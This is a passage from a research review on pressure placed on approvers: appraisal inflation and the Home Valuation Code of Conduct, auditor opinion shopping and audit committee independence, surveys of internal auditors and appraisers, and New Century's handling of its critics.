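Some of those refusals may have saved people from overpaying, but others may have come from appraisers who had become too cautious, and Ding and Nakamura worry that the code made the fall in house prices worse. Defaults are better evidence than the number of low appraisals, since a low value may be either honest or mistaken. *Appraisal inflation* (Shi and Zhang, 2015) compares refinancing loans, where a homeowner replaces one mortgage with another. After May 2009, those that went to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac defaulted less often than the others, and the bias in their appraisals fell by more. This supports the view that the code removed some appraisal inflation, provided that the two companies did not tighten their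 other standards at the same time.

*Competition and Appraisal Inflation* (Conklin, Coulson and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that the code cut appraisal bias by as much as 45 percent, from a study by Agarwal, Ambrose and Yao that also looked at refinancing. Refinancing involves no sales contract, so the code's ban on giving appraisers target values and loan amounts had no exception there, and a lender that complied left the appraiser without a number to aim at. This may be one reason the code seems to have worked better for refinancing than for purchases, although the studies measured bias in different ways.

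### More work for management companies

The failure of one appraisal management company had led to the code, but many lenders complied with it by hiring other such companies, because they found this the easiest way to show they had separated loan staff from appraisers. In Ding and Nakamura's data, these companies' share of appraisals rose from about 4.5 percent in the second quarter of 2009 to almost 48 percent at the end of 2011.

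Independent appraisers complained that they would have to work for these companies, which usually paid them less. Critics also feared that a national company would send appraisers to neighbourhoods they didn't know, or that low fees would lead them to hurry. The North Carolina Real Estate Commission, in *Home Valuation Code of Conduct* (2009), supported a law to regulate the companies after hearing complaints from consumers and brokers. Appraisals ordered through management companies were 2.5 to 7.4 percentage points more likely to come in low than those ordered directly by lenders, depending on the lender. This may be because the companies' appraisers were more independent, or because they were worse at valuing houses.

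### When appraisers compete for work

The code bans threats to withhold work, but an appraiser can still infer what kind of values bring in orders. Conklin and colleagues model this with a loan officer who keeps a list of favourite appraisers. An appraiser who thinks a house is worth slightly less than its price can round her estimate up to improve her chance of future orders, though she loses some self-respect by doing so. In the model, she inflates her estimate further when there are more appraisers for each sale.

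They tested this on loans that New Century, a large lender to people with poor credit, made between 2003 and 2006. Appraisals matched the purchase price exactly in 47 percent of cases and fell below it in only 2 percent. In cities where competition among appraisers was one standard deviation higher, the share of exact matches was 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points higher, depending on the measure of competition. This difference grew from 2003 to 2005 but was no longer statistically significant in 2006. Cities with more competition may have differed in other ways, and the loans all predate the code.

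Evidence is mixed on whether individual appraisers got more work by inflating values. Tzioumis (2017), in *Appraisers and Valuation Bias*, found that the link varied from state to state. Conklin and colleagues object that he mostly measured how far values were above the price. A loan officer has no reason to prefer an appraiser who comes in 10 percent above the price to one who matches it, because either value lets the loan proceed.

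After 2009, appraisers still competed for orders from lenders and management companies. Conklin and colleagues therefore expect some appraisal inflation to persist under the code, and they warn that making it easier to enter the profession could add to it.

### The same house, described differently

*Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* (Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu, 2024) shows how some appraisers reached the value they needed between 2013 and 2017, after Congress had written much of the code into law. An appraiser often describes the same house more than once, first when she values it for its own sale and later when she uses that sale to value another house. Both descriptions should give the house as it was when it sold, so later renovations shouldn't make them differ.

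An earlier draft, *Attribute (Mis)Reporting and Appraisal Bias*, identified 366,870 houses that the same appraiser had described twice, once when valuing the house and once when using it as a comparison to value another. In 49 percent of cases, the two descriptions differed on at least one of seven attributes, such as living area, condition or view. Many of these differences were probably careless mistakes, but on average, appraisers described a house as larger and in better condition when they were valuing it than when they were using it as a comparison.

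This could still be innocent if the appraiser measured the first house herself and later relied on public records. So Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu also examined houses that the same appraiser had used as a comparison at least twice. Making a comparison house look worse makes the house being valued look better. Appraisers reported the same comparison house as about 4 square feet smaller, and in slightly worse condition, when the deal was in danger because the contract price of the house being valued was higher than a computer estimate of its value.

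An average difference of four square feet would change a typical valuation by less than $1,000, but that average includes many appraisers who mostly reported consistently. In the published study, 31 percent of the appraisers had significantly understated a comparison house in more than a tenth of their appraisals. Among houses priced above the computer estimate, understating an attribute of the comparison house was associated with a 13 to 18 percent lower chance of a valuation below the contract price.

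The consequences for lenders were small and limited to some loans. The draft found no increase in serious delinquency (payments at least 60 days late) across all loans with an understated comparison. Among borrowers whose loans exceeded 90 percent of the house's value, serious delinquency was 6 to 15 percent more likely, depending on the attribute. This was an increase of only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, because few borrowers fell behind in those years. In the published study, the increase for highly indebted borrowers was 9.8 percent. House prices were fairly stable at the time, and inflated values would probably do more damage in a crash.

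The data begin in 2013, so they can't show whether misreporting was worse before the code. Misreporting may even have become more common afterward, if appraisers had to find their own ways to justify high values once loan officers stopped helping them.

### Knowing the price

The best evidence on how knowing the contract price affects appraisals comes from 8,533 foreclosed houses that Fannie Mae sold between 2012 and 2015. Two appraisers valued each house within six months, and nobody altered it in between. The first appraiser worked before there was a buyer, while the second had the sales contract. *Contract Price Confirmation Bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2016) found that the second value was 4.2 percent higher on average, after allowing for changes in local house prices. The published version of the paper found that appraisers who knew the contract price were more than twice as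 likely to reach it in their valuations.

Appraisers had reason to consider the contract price, since it shows what somebody is willing to pay. But if they had used it only as information, they should have moved down towards a low price as readily as up towards a high one, and they didn't. The two appraisers also had different clients. The first was helping Fannie Mae decide how to market the house, while the second was working on a loan that somebody wanted to close, so the gap between their appraisals may reflect incentives as well as knowledge.

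The last step of an appraisal, weighting the comparison sales, gives the most room for judgement. Suppose three sales, after adjustment, suggest values of $290,000, $300,000 and $316,000. The plain average is $302,000, below the contract price of $308,000. If the appraiser gives the sales weights of 10, 30 and 60 percent, she gets $308,600 and the sale can go ahead. Eriksen, Fout and colleagues examined 6.5 million appraisals from 2013 to 2017 in *The Influence of Contract Prices and Relationships on Collateral Valuation*. When a plain average would have fallen short of the contract price, appraisers used unequal weights to reach it in more than 69 percent of cases.

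Appraisers did this most for the loan officers, estate agents and lenders they worked with most often. This looks more like a favour or a wish to avoid an argument, though familiar agents may have told them useful things about the house. Dodd-Frank, the 2010 law that replaced the code, lets agents and loan officers ask appraisers to consider other sales, and appraisers get no extra pay for answering these requests. Management companies reduced the bias somewhat, which suggests that distance from the loan staff helps even when the appraiser knows the price.

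A lender could go further and withhold the contract until the appraiser had filed a value, then let her revise it with written reasons. She might still learn the asking price from an advertisement. But if she didn't know how much inflation a deal needed, she would have to overvalue houses in general to be sure of pleasing anyone. A second appraiser could detect that more easily than a few thousand dollars added only to the deals that needed it. Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu propose a different remedy, a national database that would give later appraisers the first appraiser's description of each house. An appraiser could then no longer understate the size of a comparison house without contradicting the record, though she could still choose which houses to compare and how much weight to give them.

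## Audit committees and companies that choose their own auditors

Washington Mutual put eAppraiseIT between its loan staff and the appraisers, and then pressured eAppraiseIT. A listed company's audit committee is similarly placed between the managers and the outside auditor. In the 1990s, US companies could dismiss an auditor even if their audit committee disapproved. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and dismissing the auditor, so managers lost their most direct threat against the auditor. But managers may still have a say in who joins the committee, and its members rely on them for information about the accounts. The law may have removed the pressure or shifted it from the auditor to the committee.

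### What the law changed

The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003) justifies the new rule on the grounds that an auditor who sees management as her employer, with the power to hire, fire and pay her, may not have enough reason to raise concerns. Most listed US companies had to comply by the end of October 2004.

Whether an audit committee member counts as independent depends mostly on payments from the company. A consulting fee paid to her husband counts as a payment to her, and so does a fee paid to a law firm where she is a partner. But the federal rule allows her to be an executive at a bank that lends to the company, unless the stock exchange's own rules forbid it.

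This is a smaller change than the Gujarat reform, because the audit committee is part of the company's own board and the company still pays the auditor.

### The opinion a company would have received

Opinion shopping usually begins when an auditor doubts that a company will survive the coming year and plans to say so in her opinion. This statement, called a going-concern warning, can lower the company's share price and make borrowing harder, so the managers look for an auditor who won't give one.

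Comparing the last opinion from a company's old auditor with the first from its new one can hide successful opinion shopping, because troubled companies often get worse. Early US studies made this comparison, found no general improvement, and concluded that opinion shopping was futile. Suppose 50 of 100 failing companies received a warning last year, and 80 would receive one this year if they all kept their auditors. If they all switch and 60 receive one, switching has prevented 20 warnings, even though the number rose from 50 to 60.

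Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, therefore estimated what would have happened if each company had made the opposite decision. His method has two steps. The first is a statistical model of audit opinions, based on the company's finances, its previous opinion and whether it has just changed auditor. The model gives each company two probabilities, and the difference between them is what the company gains by switching:

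gain from switching = P(unfavourable opinion if it keeps its auditor) − P(unfavourable opinion if it switches)

The second step tests whether companies with more to gain from dismissing their auditors are more likely to do so, and in Britain they were. The method also detects companies that keep an auditor because she is lenient, which a study of switches alone would miss.

Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, repeated the analysis with US data from 1996 to 1998, covering 828 dismissals and 18,445 cases where the company kept its auditor. New auditors were tougher than old ones on companies whose previous opinion was clean, but more lenient on those whose previous opinion was unfavourable. Companies with more to gain from switching were again significantly more likely to switch.

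Lennox attributes 17 percent of the dismissals to opinion shopping. On average, switching auditors lowered the predicted chance of an unfavourable opinion by 18 percentage points in these cases and raised it by about 2 points in the others. The other dismissals were nearly five times as common, so the average drop across all dismissals was less than 2 points, which is why the earlier studies had missed the opinion shopping.

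The dismissals that looked like opinion shopping also came later, on average 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for the rest. Waiting can give a company a better idea of what its current auditor will say, and it leaves the new auditor less time to find problems. The company may also have needed the time to find a compliant auditor. Lennox suggests that regulators could ban late changes of auditor.

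He inferred the motive from the predicted gain, so his 17 percent could include companies that wanted a cheaper audit and happened to get a more lenient one. About a fifth of the companies gave a reason for the dismissal, most often lower fees. Leaving those companies out made little difference to the result.

### When the committee disapproved

US companies had to disclose whether their audit committee had approved a change of auditor. Committees approved 38 percent of the dismissals that Lennox classed as opinion shopping and 65 percent of the others. A missing approval could mean that the committee objected or that nobody asked it. Committees met about as often in the opinion-shopping cases as in the rest, so Lennox concludes that many of them took part and objected.

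His data cover only dismissals that went ahead, so none of their objections saved the auditor. If a committee privately told the chief executive to keep the auditor and he did, no filing recorded it. The figures therefore can't show how often committees prevented opinion shopping.

Independent members were more likely to leave committees that, by Lennox's estimate, had disapproved of opinion shopping. The difference was not significant for members with ties to management. Managers may have pushed the independent members out, or the members may have resigned to avoid being associated with the decision. The filings didn't show which happened. In either case, the company lost some of the people most likely to object the next time.

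Sarbanes-Oxley ended the practice these companies had used, because the audit committee must now decide whether to dismiss the auditor. But it also gave managers more reason to care who sits on the committee.

### Opinion shopping since 2004

If the new committees had resisted managers effectively, opinion shopping should have become less common, but it did so only temporarily. Jong-Hag Choi and three colleagues studied about 3,560 distressed US companies over nine years, counting a company as distressed if it made a loss or its operations used more cash than they brought in. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) reports that they found opinion shopping fell sharply in 2004 to 2006 and then returned to its earlier level.

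The temporary fall in opinion shopping may not have been due to the committees. The US had just set up the PCAOB to regulate auditors, and there had recently been large accounting scandals that people still remembered. The later rise is easier to interpret, because the rule on audit committees was still in force and was evidently not enough to keep opinion shopping down.

Choi and his colleagues estimate that 57 percent of the distressed companies shopped for opinions, but many of these companies probably kept their auditor out of habit. The researchers counted a company as a shopper if it made whichever choice, staying or switching, their analysis found more likely to avoid a going-concern warning. A company choosing at random would make that choice half the time.

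The shoppers received warnings in 16 percent of cases and the others in 28 percent. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since shoppers are the companies whose choice of auditor made a warning less likely. The bankruptcy figures are more worrying. Among the 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy, 45 percent of the shoppers had received clean opinions, which gave investors no warning, compared with 19 percent of the others.

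Among the shoppers, only those that changed auditor were more likely than companies that hadn't shopped to misstate their accounts and later restate them. Choi and his colleagues think a new auditor is easier to press because she has spent money getting to know a client and needs to keep it long enough to earn that money back. The audit firms that took on the most of these companies tended to be outside the Big Four, the four largest accounting firms, and so had less reputation to lose.

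Managers may also want an auditor who will accept a particular number. For example, a company must estimate how long its machines will last. If it spreads the cost of a $1 million machine over ten years instead of five, the yearly expense falls from $200,000 to $100,000 and profit rises by the difference. In *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, DeFond, Zhang and Zhao (2018) collected changes in such estimates from the filings of 1,528 companies that switched auditors between 2004 and 2015, when audit committees were already supposed to be in charge of choosing auditors.

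Companies made a discretionary change that raised profit in 2 percent of company-years in the three years before a switch, and in about 4.5 percent in the three years after. Changes that outsiders forced on companies, such as lawsuit settlements, did not become more common. Companies that raised their profits this way after a switch were also more likely to have to correct their earnings downward later, and their shares did worse.

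A company in difficulty might change auditors and also stretch its estimates, without having chosen the new auditor for that purpose. But DeFond and colleagues found that companies tended to move to auditors whose other clients were more likely to report changes that raised profit, which suggests that at least some companies chose an auditor for leniency. The new auditor may not have been knowingly lenient, because a newcomer knows less about the business and is easier to fool. More than 95 percent of company-years after a switch contained no such change, so most switches probably had other reasons.

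Opinion shopping also seems to increase when a clean opinion is worth more. The American Accounting Association's *Investor Sentiment and Audit Opinion Shopping* describes a study in which companies shopped more for clean opinions on their internal controls (the procedures that keep the accounts accurate) when investors were enthusiastic about the market. This fits the simple model of pressure if a clean opinion brings in more money at such times.

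### A different partner at the same firm

An audit committee appoints an accounting firm, but a partner at the firm runs the audit. A company that wants a more lenient opinion might keep the firm and get the partner replaced, which attracts less attention than dismissing the firm.

In *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016) applied Lennox's method to changes of audit partner in China, where partners' names are public. They found that companies succeeded in getting better opinions by influencing which partner the audit firm assigned. In an earlier version of the study, they also reported that less conservative partners tended to replace more conservative ones. Chen and colleagues found that the junior partner who ran the audit was more likely to be replaced than the senior partner who reviewed it.

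The Chinese result may not hold elsewhere. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to a long series of Spanish data. It found that companies successfully shopped between audit firms, but found no evidence that they did so between partners. Whether companies can shop between firms or between partners seems to depend on how a country's audit market works.

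Companies can also have good reasons to seek a second opinion. Chen, Francis and Hou (2019), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, studied companies that moved to another office of the same accounting firm. Those that got a better opinion were mostly at low risk of bankruptcy, and they tended to choose offices that made few "Type I errors" (warnings about companies that go on to survive). Their reported earnings were also of higher quality afterwards than those of companies that tried and failed to get a better opinion. The successful companies seem to have been avoiding a mistaken warning. An audit committee that treated every request for a new auditor as an attempt to hide something would sometimes protect a bad auditor.

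### Who picks the committee

A chief executive who can no longer choose the auditor may still influence the choice of directors. In *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, Shivdasani and Yermack found that companies appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with conflicts of interest when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or when there was no such committee. Share prices also reacted less favourably to the appointment of an independent director if the chief executive had been involved, which suggests that investors doubted the director's independence.

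Rules now keep chief executives out of the formal process of nominating directors. Bedford and colleagues (2023), in *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts*, argue that powerful chief executives get around these rules through informal channels, such as friends on the nominating committee. Companies with powerful chief executives were less likely to put an effective accounting expert in charge of the audit committee. Companies without such experts made more use of accounting discretion to meet or just beat analysts' forecasts.

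Bedford and colleagues looked for evidence that the experts avoided companies with domineering chief executives, which could also explain the weak committees, and found none. This makes it more likely that the companies chose weak committees, although it doesn't prove that the missing experts would have stopped the chief executives from managing the figures.

Another measure of a chief executive's influence is the proportion of directors who joined the board after his appointment, whom researchers call co-opted. *The Monitoring Effectiveness of Co-opted Audit Committees* (Cassell, Myers and colleagues, 2018) applies this measure to audit committees. If the chief executive took over in 2015 and three of the committee's four members joined the board later, the committee is 75 percent co-opted, even if all four are legally independent.

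*Co-opted Boards* (2014) applies the measure to whole boards. As the co-opted share rose, the chief executive became less likely to lose his job over poor results, and his pay rose but did not become more dependent on performance. The share of directors who were independent and had joined the board before him predicted the quality of monitoring better than the usual measure of independence. A director can meet the legal test of independence and still feel that she owes her seat to the chief executive.

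A weakness of this evidence is that co-option and gentle monitoring could appear together even if no director felt any loyalty. A chief executive who does well tends to stay, and the longer he stays, the more directors arrive after him. A board that has watched him succeed for ten years may also forgive one bad year. Researchers can't easily adjust for the trust he has earned, even if they adjust for his time in office.

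*Board co-option and audit quality* examined 9,605 company-years in the US and found that companies with more co-opted directors were less likely to hire a Big Four auditor and paid lower audit fees, the study's two measures of audit quality. The result held when the researchers matched similar companies with each other. But fees are a rough guide to quality. Lower fees may mean that the directors wanted a less thorough audit, or only that the company had simple accounts and needed less auditing.

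### Friends of the chief executive

In *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, Lennox points out that companies would not normally disclose a friendship between the chief executive and a committee member. Some financial ties also went unreported. Enron, the energy company whose collapse helped bring about Sarbanes-Oxley, did not disclose in its filings that it had given money to organisations connected with two members of its audit committee.

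Bruynseels and Cardinaels (2014), in *The audit committee*, looked for ties between chief executives and audit committee members at listed US companies from 2004 to 2008, when the stricter rules on independence already applied. They used a commercial database with profiles of some 600,000 business leaders. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2014), they counted a tie if the two had worked for the same company or served on the same board elsewhere, had graduated from the same institution, or were friends. Companies with such ties had weaker oversight on several measures, particularly when the tie was a friendship.

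There are two plausible explanations. A friend may find it hard to accuse the chief executive of inflating profits, in which case even an honest chief executive who appointed a friend in good faith would have weakened the check on himself. Or a chief executive who already intends to inflate profits may make sure that a friend gets the seat. In that case the company's accounts would have been at risk before the friend arrived, and banning friends from the committee would only lead him to find a compliant stranger.

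Some ties may help audit committees. The American Accounting Association's *Threat to quality if alumnus of a company's audit firm sits on* reports a study of committee members who had once been partners at the firm that audited the company. These companies had higher audit quality, lower fees and more timely reports, though one might expect former partners to go easy on their old colleagues. A former partner knows how an audit works and which answers to question further. She also has a tie to the auditor, who is the approver here, while a friend of the chief executive has a tie to the proposer.

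### Weak committees or troubled companies

The simplest evidence for independent committees comes from companies caught committing fraud. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2000) compared fraud cases in technology, health care and financial services with companies in the same industries that had no known fraud. In all three industries, the fraud companies had audit committees that were less independent and had less support from internal auditors. In technology and health care, their committees also met less often.

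A manager who plans to falsify the accounts has good reason to avoid an independent audit committee, so the weak committee and the fraud may both result from the manager's intentions. Klein (1998) found in *Economic Determinants of Audit Committee Composition and Activity* that the make-up of audit committees varied with how much monitoring a company needed and how likely it was to face lawsuits. If companies choose committees to suit their circumstances, comparing strong and weak committees also means comparing different kinds of company.

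Trouble at a company may also weaken a once-strong audit committee. *More than solely reactive* treats directors' departures from the committee as something that can happen in anticipation of a misstatement as well as after one. A researcher who looks at the committee only in the year the misstatement comes out might then blame the misstatement on a lack of good directors, when the good directors had left because they saw it coming.

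In Lennox's US data, opinion shopping accounted for about 30 percent of dismissals at companies without an audit committee and 14 percent at companies with one. The difference was no longer significant after he controlled for company size.

The other early evidence that Lennox reviews is mixed. Among companies in financial distress, auditors gave more going-concern warnings where the committee was independent of management, as one would expect if independence protects the auditor. Another study found that companies with fully independent committees managed their earnings about as much as others. Sarbanes-Oxley forced independence on companies that hadn't chosen it, which might have settled the matter, but it changed so much else at the same time that the years before and after 2002 are hard to compare.

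### What committee members do

A committee can be independent of management and still accept whatever management tells it. For *The Audit Committee Oversight Process*, Beasley and colleagues (2009) interviewed 42 audit committee members at listed US companies to find out whether the committees really monitored the accounts or mainly kept up the appearance of doing so, which they call ceremonial oversight. A member who only listens to a presentation and signs the minutes is providing ceremonial oversight. Substantive work would include asking the auditor in private which estimates she would have set differently.

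Many interviewees said they tried to monitor effectively and avoided joining ceremonial committees. But the interviews showed both substantive and ceremonial behaviour in each of the six areas of committee work studied, so the same member may be thorough about one task and perfunctory about another. The study can't show how common each kind of behaviour is, because people who agree to be interviewed about their diligence are probably more diligent than average, or at least want to appear so. It also doesn't compare what members said with whether their companies later had to correct their accounts.

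The chief executive's influence is also a concern for governance committees, which oversee matters such as how well the board itself performs. Drawing on interviews, *The Governance Committee Process for U.S. Publicly Traded Firms* lists four threats to these committees' work, including significant involvement by the chief executive and an uncommitted chair.

Even a diligent committee depends on others for its facts. The SEC acknowledged this in its 2003 rule, noting that managers may have little incentive to report their own questionable practices. It therefore required every audit committee to set up a way for employees to report accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously. A clerk who has seen a backdated invoice can tell the committee without going through the finance director, as long as she knows the channel exists and trusts it to protect her. The committee can also hire its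 own lawyers and accountants at the company's expense.

*How U.S. audit committees oversee internal control over financial reporting* found that committees spent the most time on the company's general attitude to control and on how it monitors its controls. Controls over revenue were among the areas they spent the least time on, yet faked or inflated revenue was the most common kind of fraud among the technology companies in the fraud study.

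## What approvers and official inquiries report

Researchers can survey approvers about what people said to them before a decision. Official investigators can read the e-mails, though inquiries usually begin only after something has gone badly wrong. A company's filings may show that it changed auditors, and a bank's records may show that a loan went bad, but neither shows these exchanges.

### What internal auditors say

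Most of the survey evidence comes from internal auditors, who are approvers only in a loose sense because they normally can't forbid anything. But their reports go to the board, and managers can lose their bonuses over an unfavorable report, so they have a reason to want it changed.

Larry Rittenberg, an accounting professor, and Patricia Miller, of the accounting firm Deloitte, surveyed 494 heads of internal audit in North America. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Internal pressures challenge internal auditors' objectivity* (2015), 55 percent said they had been directed at least once to omit or modify an important finding, and 49 percent said they had been told to stay out of a high-risk area. Some also reported pressure to find problems, with 32 percent saying they had been asked to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against a colleague.

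The Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015) mentions physical threats, threats of dismissal, and cuts to audit staff and budgets. The cuts are harder to interpret than the threats, because a company short of money cuts many departments, and an auditor who has just delivered an unwelcome report may take an ordinary cut as punishment.

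Rittenberg also described pressure to keep a finding from certain people so that they could later deny knowing about it. An executive who succeeds in this does not need to change a superior's decision, because the superior never sees the case.

The Institute of Internal Auditors ran a much larger survey in early 2015, with 14,518 respondents in 166 countries. Rittenberg reports in *Ethics and Pressure* that 23 percent of those who answered the question had at some time been directed to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding. Sixty-five percent said this had never happened, and 11 percent preferred not to answer.

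Rittenberg writes that these results corroborate the North American ones. But among heads of internal audit, the figure was 29 percent in the global survey, compared with 55 percent in the North American one. The wording may explain part of the gap. The global survey's question specified "valid" findings and "significant" changes, so an audit head who had once agreed to soften a paragraph could reasonably have answered no. The global survey also covered many more countries, but among its North American auditors of all ranks, the figure was only 25 percent.

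The survey also asked who had applied the pressure. Respondents could name more than one source:

| Source of the pressure | Heads of internal audit | Directors and managers | Staff auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internal audit department | 9% | 34% | 44% |
| Chief executive | 38% | 24% | 15% |
| Operations managers | 25% | 26% | 21% |
| Chief financial officer | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Board of directors | 12% | 9% | 7% |
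| Audit committee | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Staff auditors most often named their own department as the source of pressure. Rittenberg suggests that inexperienced auditors may raise trivial points or write them up badly, in which case a supervisor who strikes them out is doing her job. Alternatively, the pressure may start higher up. A chief executive might press the head of audit, who then tells a junior auditor to drop a finding. The junior would see only an order from her own boss. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is common, rules that protect only the head of audit won't protect the auditors who write the findings.

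Some heads of audit said the pressure came from the board or its audit committee, which are supposed to protect them from management. Management also had direct power over many audit heads. In North America, managers formally evaluated the performance of 61 percent of them.

A smaller group of 278 respondents described what the dispute was about. Between 70 and 77 percent of them, depending on the size of the audit department, said the audit would have reflected badly on important operations managers. Far fewer mentioned executives misusing company money. Managers seem mostly to have been trying to avoid embarrassment rather than hide fraud.

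### What resisting costs

The global survey asked auditors whether they or their colleagues had suffered for resisting pressure. A third reported exclusion from meetings, 18 percent lost opportunities, and 4 percent budget cuts. One percent reported a demotion, and 1 percent a pay cut. Another 13 percent mentioned other consequences, including gossip, frozen pay rises, the loss of a job, and a company outsourcing its whole audit function.

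Bank supervisors and stock exchanges have concentrated on pay and dismissal, where rules are much easier to write than rules against excluding someone from meetings. Yet a manager who punishes an auditor for a finding by excluding her from meetings may also make her next finding less likely. If she no longer hears about a new product until it is on sale, she knows less when she inspects it, which makes her more like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model.

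These figures probably understate the worst outcomes. The institute recruited through its mailing lists, websites, newsletters and social media, which are less likely to reach auditors who lost their jobs and left the profession.

### Appraisers and Boeing engineers

Appraisers reported more pressure than internal auditors did. October Research, a publisher of a trade newsletter on property valuation, surveyed appraisers in 2003 and again about three years later, when the housing market was weakening. Harney reports in *Appraiser pressure at pandemic proportions* that the share who said somebody had tried to influence their valuations rose from 55 percent to 90 percent.

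In the second survey, of 1,200 appraisers, 71 percent named mortgage brokers as a source of pressure, 56 percent estate agents, 35 percent consumers (mostly sellers), 33 percent lenders and 25 percent appraisal management companies. Three quarters reported bad consequences for refusing to raise a value. After refusing, 68 percent of them had lost a client and 45 percent had gone unpaid for an appraisal.

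Alan Hummel was an executive at Forsythe Appraisals, a large valuation firm that co-sponsored the survey. He thought falling sales explained the increase, because everyone involved in a sale now needed it to go through. This fits the simple model of pressure. A weak market also makes it harder to justify a price from recent sales, so more deals would have depended on a generous appraiser.

Hummel also described brokers "dialing for values", phoning one appraiser after another to ask whether she could reach a certain figure and giving the job to whoever said yes. Appraisers who said no weren't threatened, but they didn't get the work. A survey of appraisers can detect this practice, but a lender's file would contain only the valuation by the appraiser who agreed.

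He said that the vast majority of appraisers refused to submit inflated values. Hardly any appraisals for New Century's loans came in below the purchase price, which is hard to reconcile with his claim, although honest appraisers who had turned the job down would be missing from those records. Forsythe also had an interest in the matter, since a firm that won't inflate values loses business to firms that will. Hummel wanted Congress to make pressuring an appraiser a federal crime.

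Boeing employs some of the engineers who approve its designs, but they act for the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, when they certify that a design meets its rules. In a survey that Boeing ran among these engineers in 2016, 39 percent perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft made these results public. Some engineers may have kept quiet because their employer ran the survey. Someone who is afraid to report pressure may also be afraid to mention it in a company questionnaire.

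### What “ever pressured” measures

None of these percentages measures how often approvers give in. If an internal auditor writes 300 findings over 15 years and refuses the one time a manager tells her to drop one, she is counted in the 23 percent, and so is a colleague who gets such demands every month and always obeys. A profession in which 90 percent have faced pressure and nearly all of them resisted may protect the public better than one in which 20 percent have faced it and all of them gave in.

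Rittenberg loses sight of this distinction at one point. He writes that about 23 percent of certified auditors "were pressured into changing audit findings". The survey had asked whether they received such directions at least once a year, and it had not asked whether they complied. (Among auditors without a certificate, the figure was 28 percent. Only 1,175 people answered this question.)

Another problem is that "ever" covers a whole career. Of the auditors under 30, 21 percent had met pressure, compared with 28 percent of those aged 60 or over. (Rittenberg's commentary describes pressure as falling with age, but the figures in his chart rise.) If 21 percent of auditors met pressure in their first five years and everyone faced the same risk in each later five-year period, about 76 percent would have met it after 30 years. The oldest group's figure may be so much lower because older auditors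 have forgotten early incidents, because some of those who met pressure left the profession, or because the same few people meet it repeatedly.

The published figure of 23 percent is less precise than it looks, because only 10,055 of the 14,518 respondents responded to the question about pressure. The true share among all respondents would be 16 percent if none of those who skipped the question or preferred not to say had faced pressure, and 54 percent if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely.

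Rittenberg suspects that many who preferred not to answer had something to hide, and he often adds them to those who reported pressure, for a total of 34 percent. In China (including Taiwan and Hong Kong), 9 percent reported pressure and 26 percent preferred not to say. Those who didn't say may have been afraid, or they may have been wary of telling a foreign organisation anything bad about their employer. Non-answers also affect comparisons between companies. In audit departments with at least 1,000 people, 21 percent reported pressure, compared with 27 percent in departments of one to three, but the share who preferred not to answer was twice as high in the larger departments.

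October Research gave a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points for its survey of appraisers. That is the standard figure for a random sample of 1,200, and it covers only chance variation in who is sampled. The error could be much larger if appraisers who were angry about pressure were more likely to return the questionnaire. The rise from 55 to 90 percent is better evidence than either figure alone, provided the two surveys attracted similar people.

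People may also disagree about what counts as pressure. Rittenberg accepts that some pressure comes from honest disagreement about the facts or what they imply. An auditor may remember even a manager's well-founded correction as pressure to change her report.

The surveys are likely to miss capture altogether, because captured approvers can truthfully answer that they have never felt pressure. Low figures could therefore mean that approvers are well protected or that they are thoroughly captured. To find out which, researchers would have to ask approvers how many demands they received in the past year, how many they gave in to, and what happened afterwards. The researchers would then have to check a sample of the approvers' decisions, because few people will admit to giving in.

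### New Century's quality department

Unlike surveys, inquiries can show the order in which things happened. New Century, whose appraisals Conklin and colleagues studied, was once the second-largest US subprime lender. It made money by lending to people with poor credit and selling the loans to investment banks. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *All In*, a chapter from the official US report on the crisis of 2007 and 2008, describes how New Century's managers dealt with two departments that criticised the loans.

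The quality assurance staff had found severe errors in the loans they audited, including signs of predatory lending and breaches of the law. Brad Morrice, then the chief operating officer and later the chief executive, recommended removing these results from the statistics the company used to track its loans. Afterwards the company closed the department and dismissed its staff.

Internal audit also found faults, rating the loan production department "unsatisfactory" in seven of nine reviews. Patrick Flanagan, the president of the subsidiary that made the loans, cut internal audit's budget and complained in a memo that the group was trying to dictate business practices. Heads of audit in Rittenberg and Miller's survey suspected that budget cuts were a form of pressure, and in this case Flanagan's memo gives the reason for the cut.

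Both departments checked loans after the fact, so they couldn't stop one and could only report problems to someone who could act. The managers who received those reports also ran the business that made the loans, and they had a good deal to gain from ignoring the problems. The Los Angeles Times' *Lender inflated its profit, report says* reports that Michael Missal, the investigator appointed by the bankruptcy court, found that improper accounting had overstated profits and given top executives millions of dollars in inflated or undeserved bonuses. Missal also blamed the outside auditor, KPMG, which disagreed.

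In 2004, New Century staff recommended tighter credit standards, but senior managers largely rejected or ignored the advice, according to National Mortgage News' *Probe Faults New Century Management*. The company filed for bankruptcy in April 2007.

Other people could have refused these loans too. *The risk of relying on reputational capital* (Frankel, 2009), a case study from the Bank for International Settlements, follows a loan from the broker to the lender. An independent mortgage broker usually brought in the borrower. If the loan was too large for the value of the house, the broker routinely asked New Century to waive its limit. A waiver made sense if the broker knew something that made the borrower safer than the file suggested, but New Century made little or no effort to find out. The broker collected a fee whether or not the borrower repaid.

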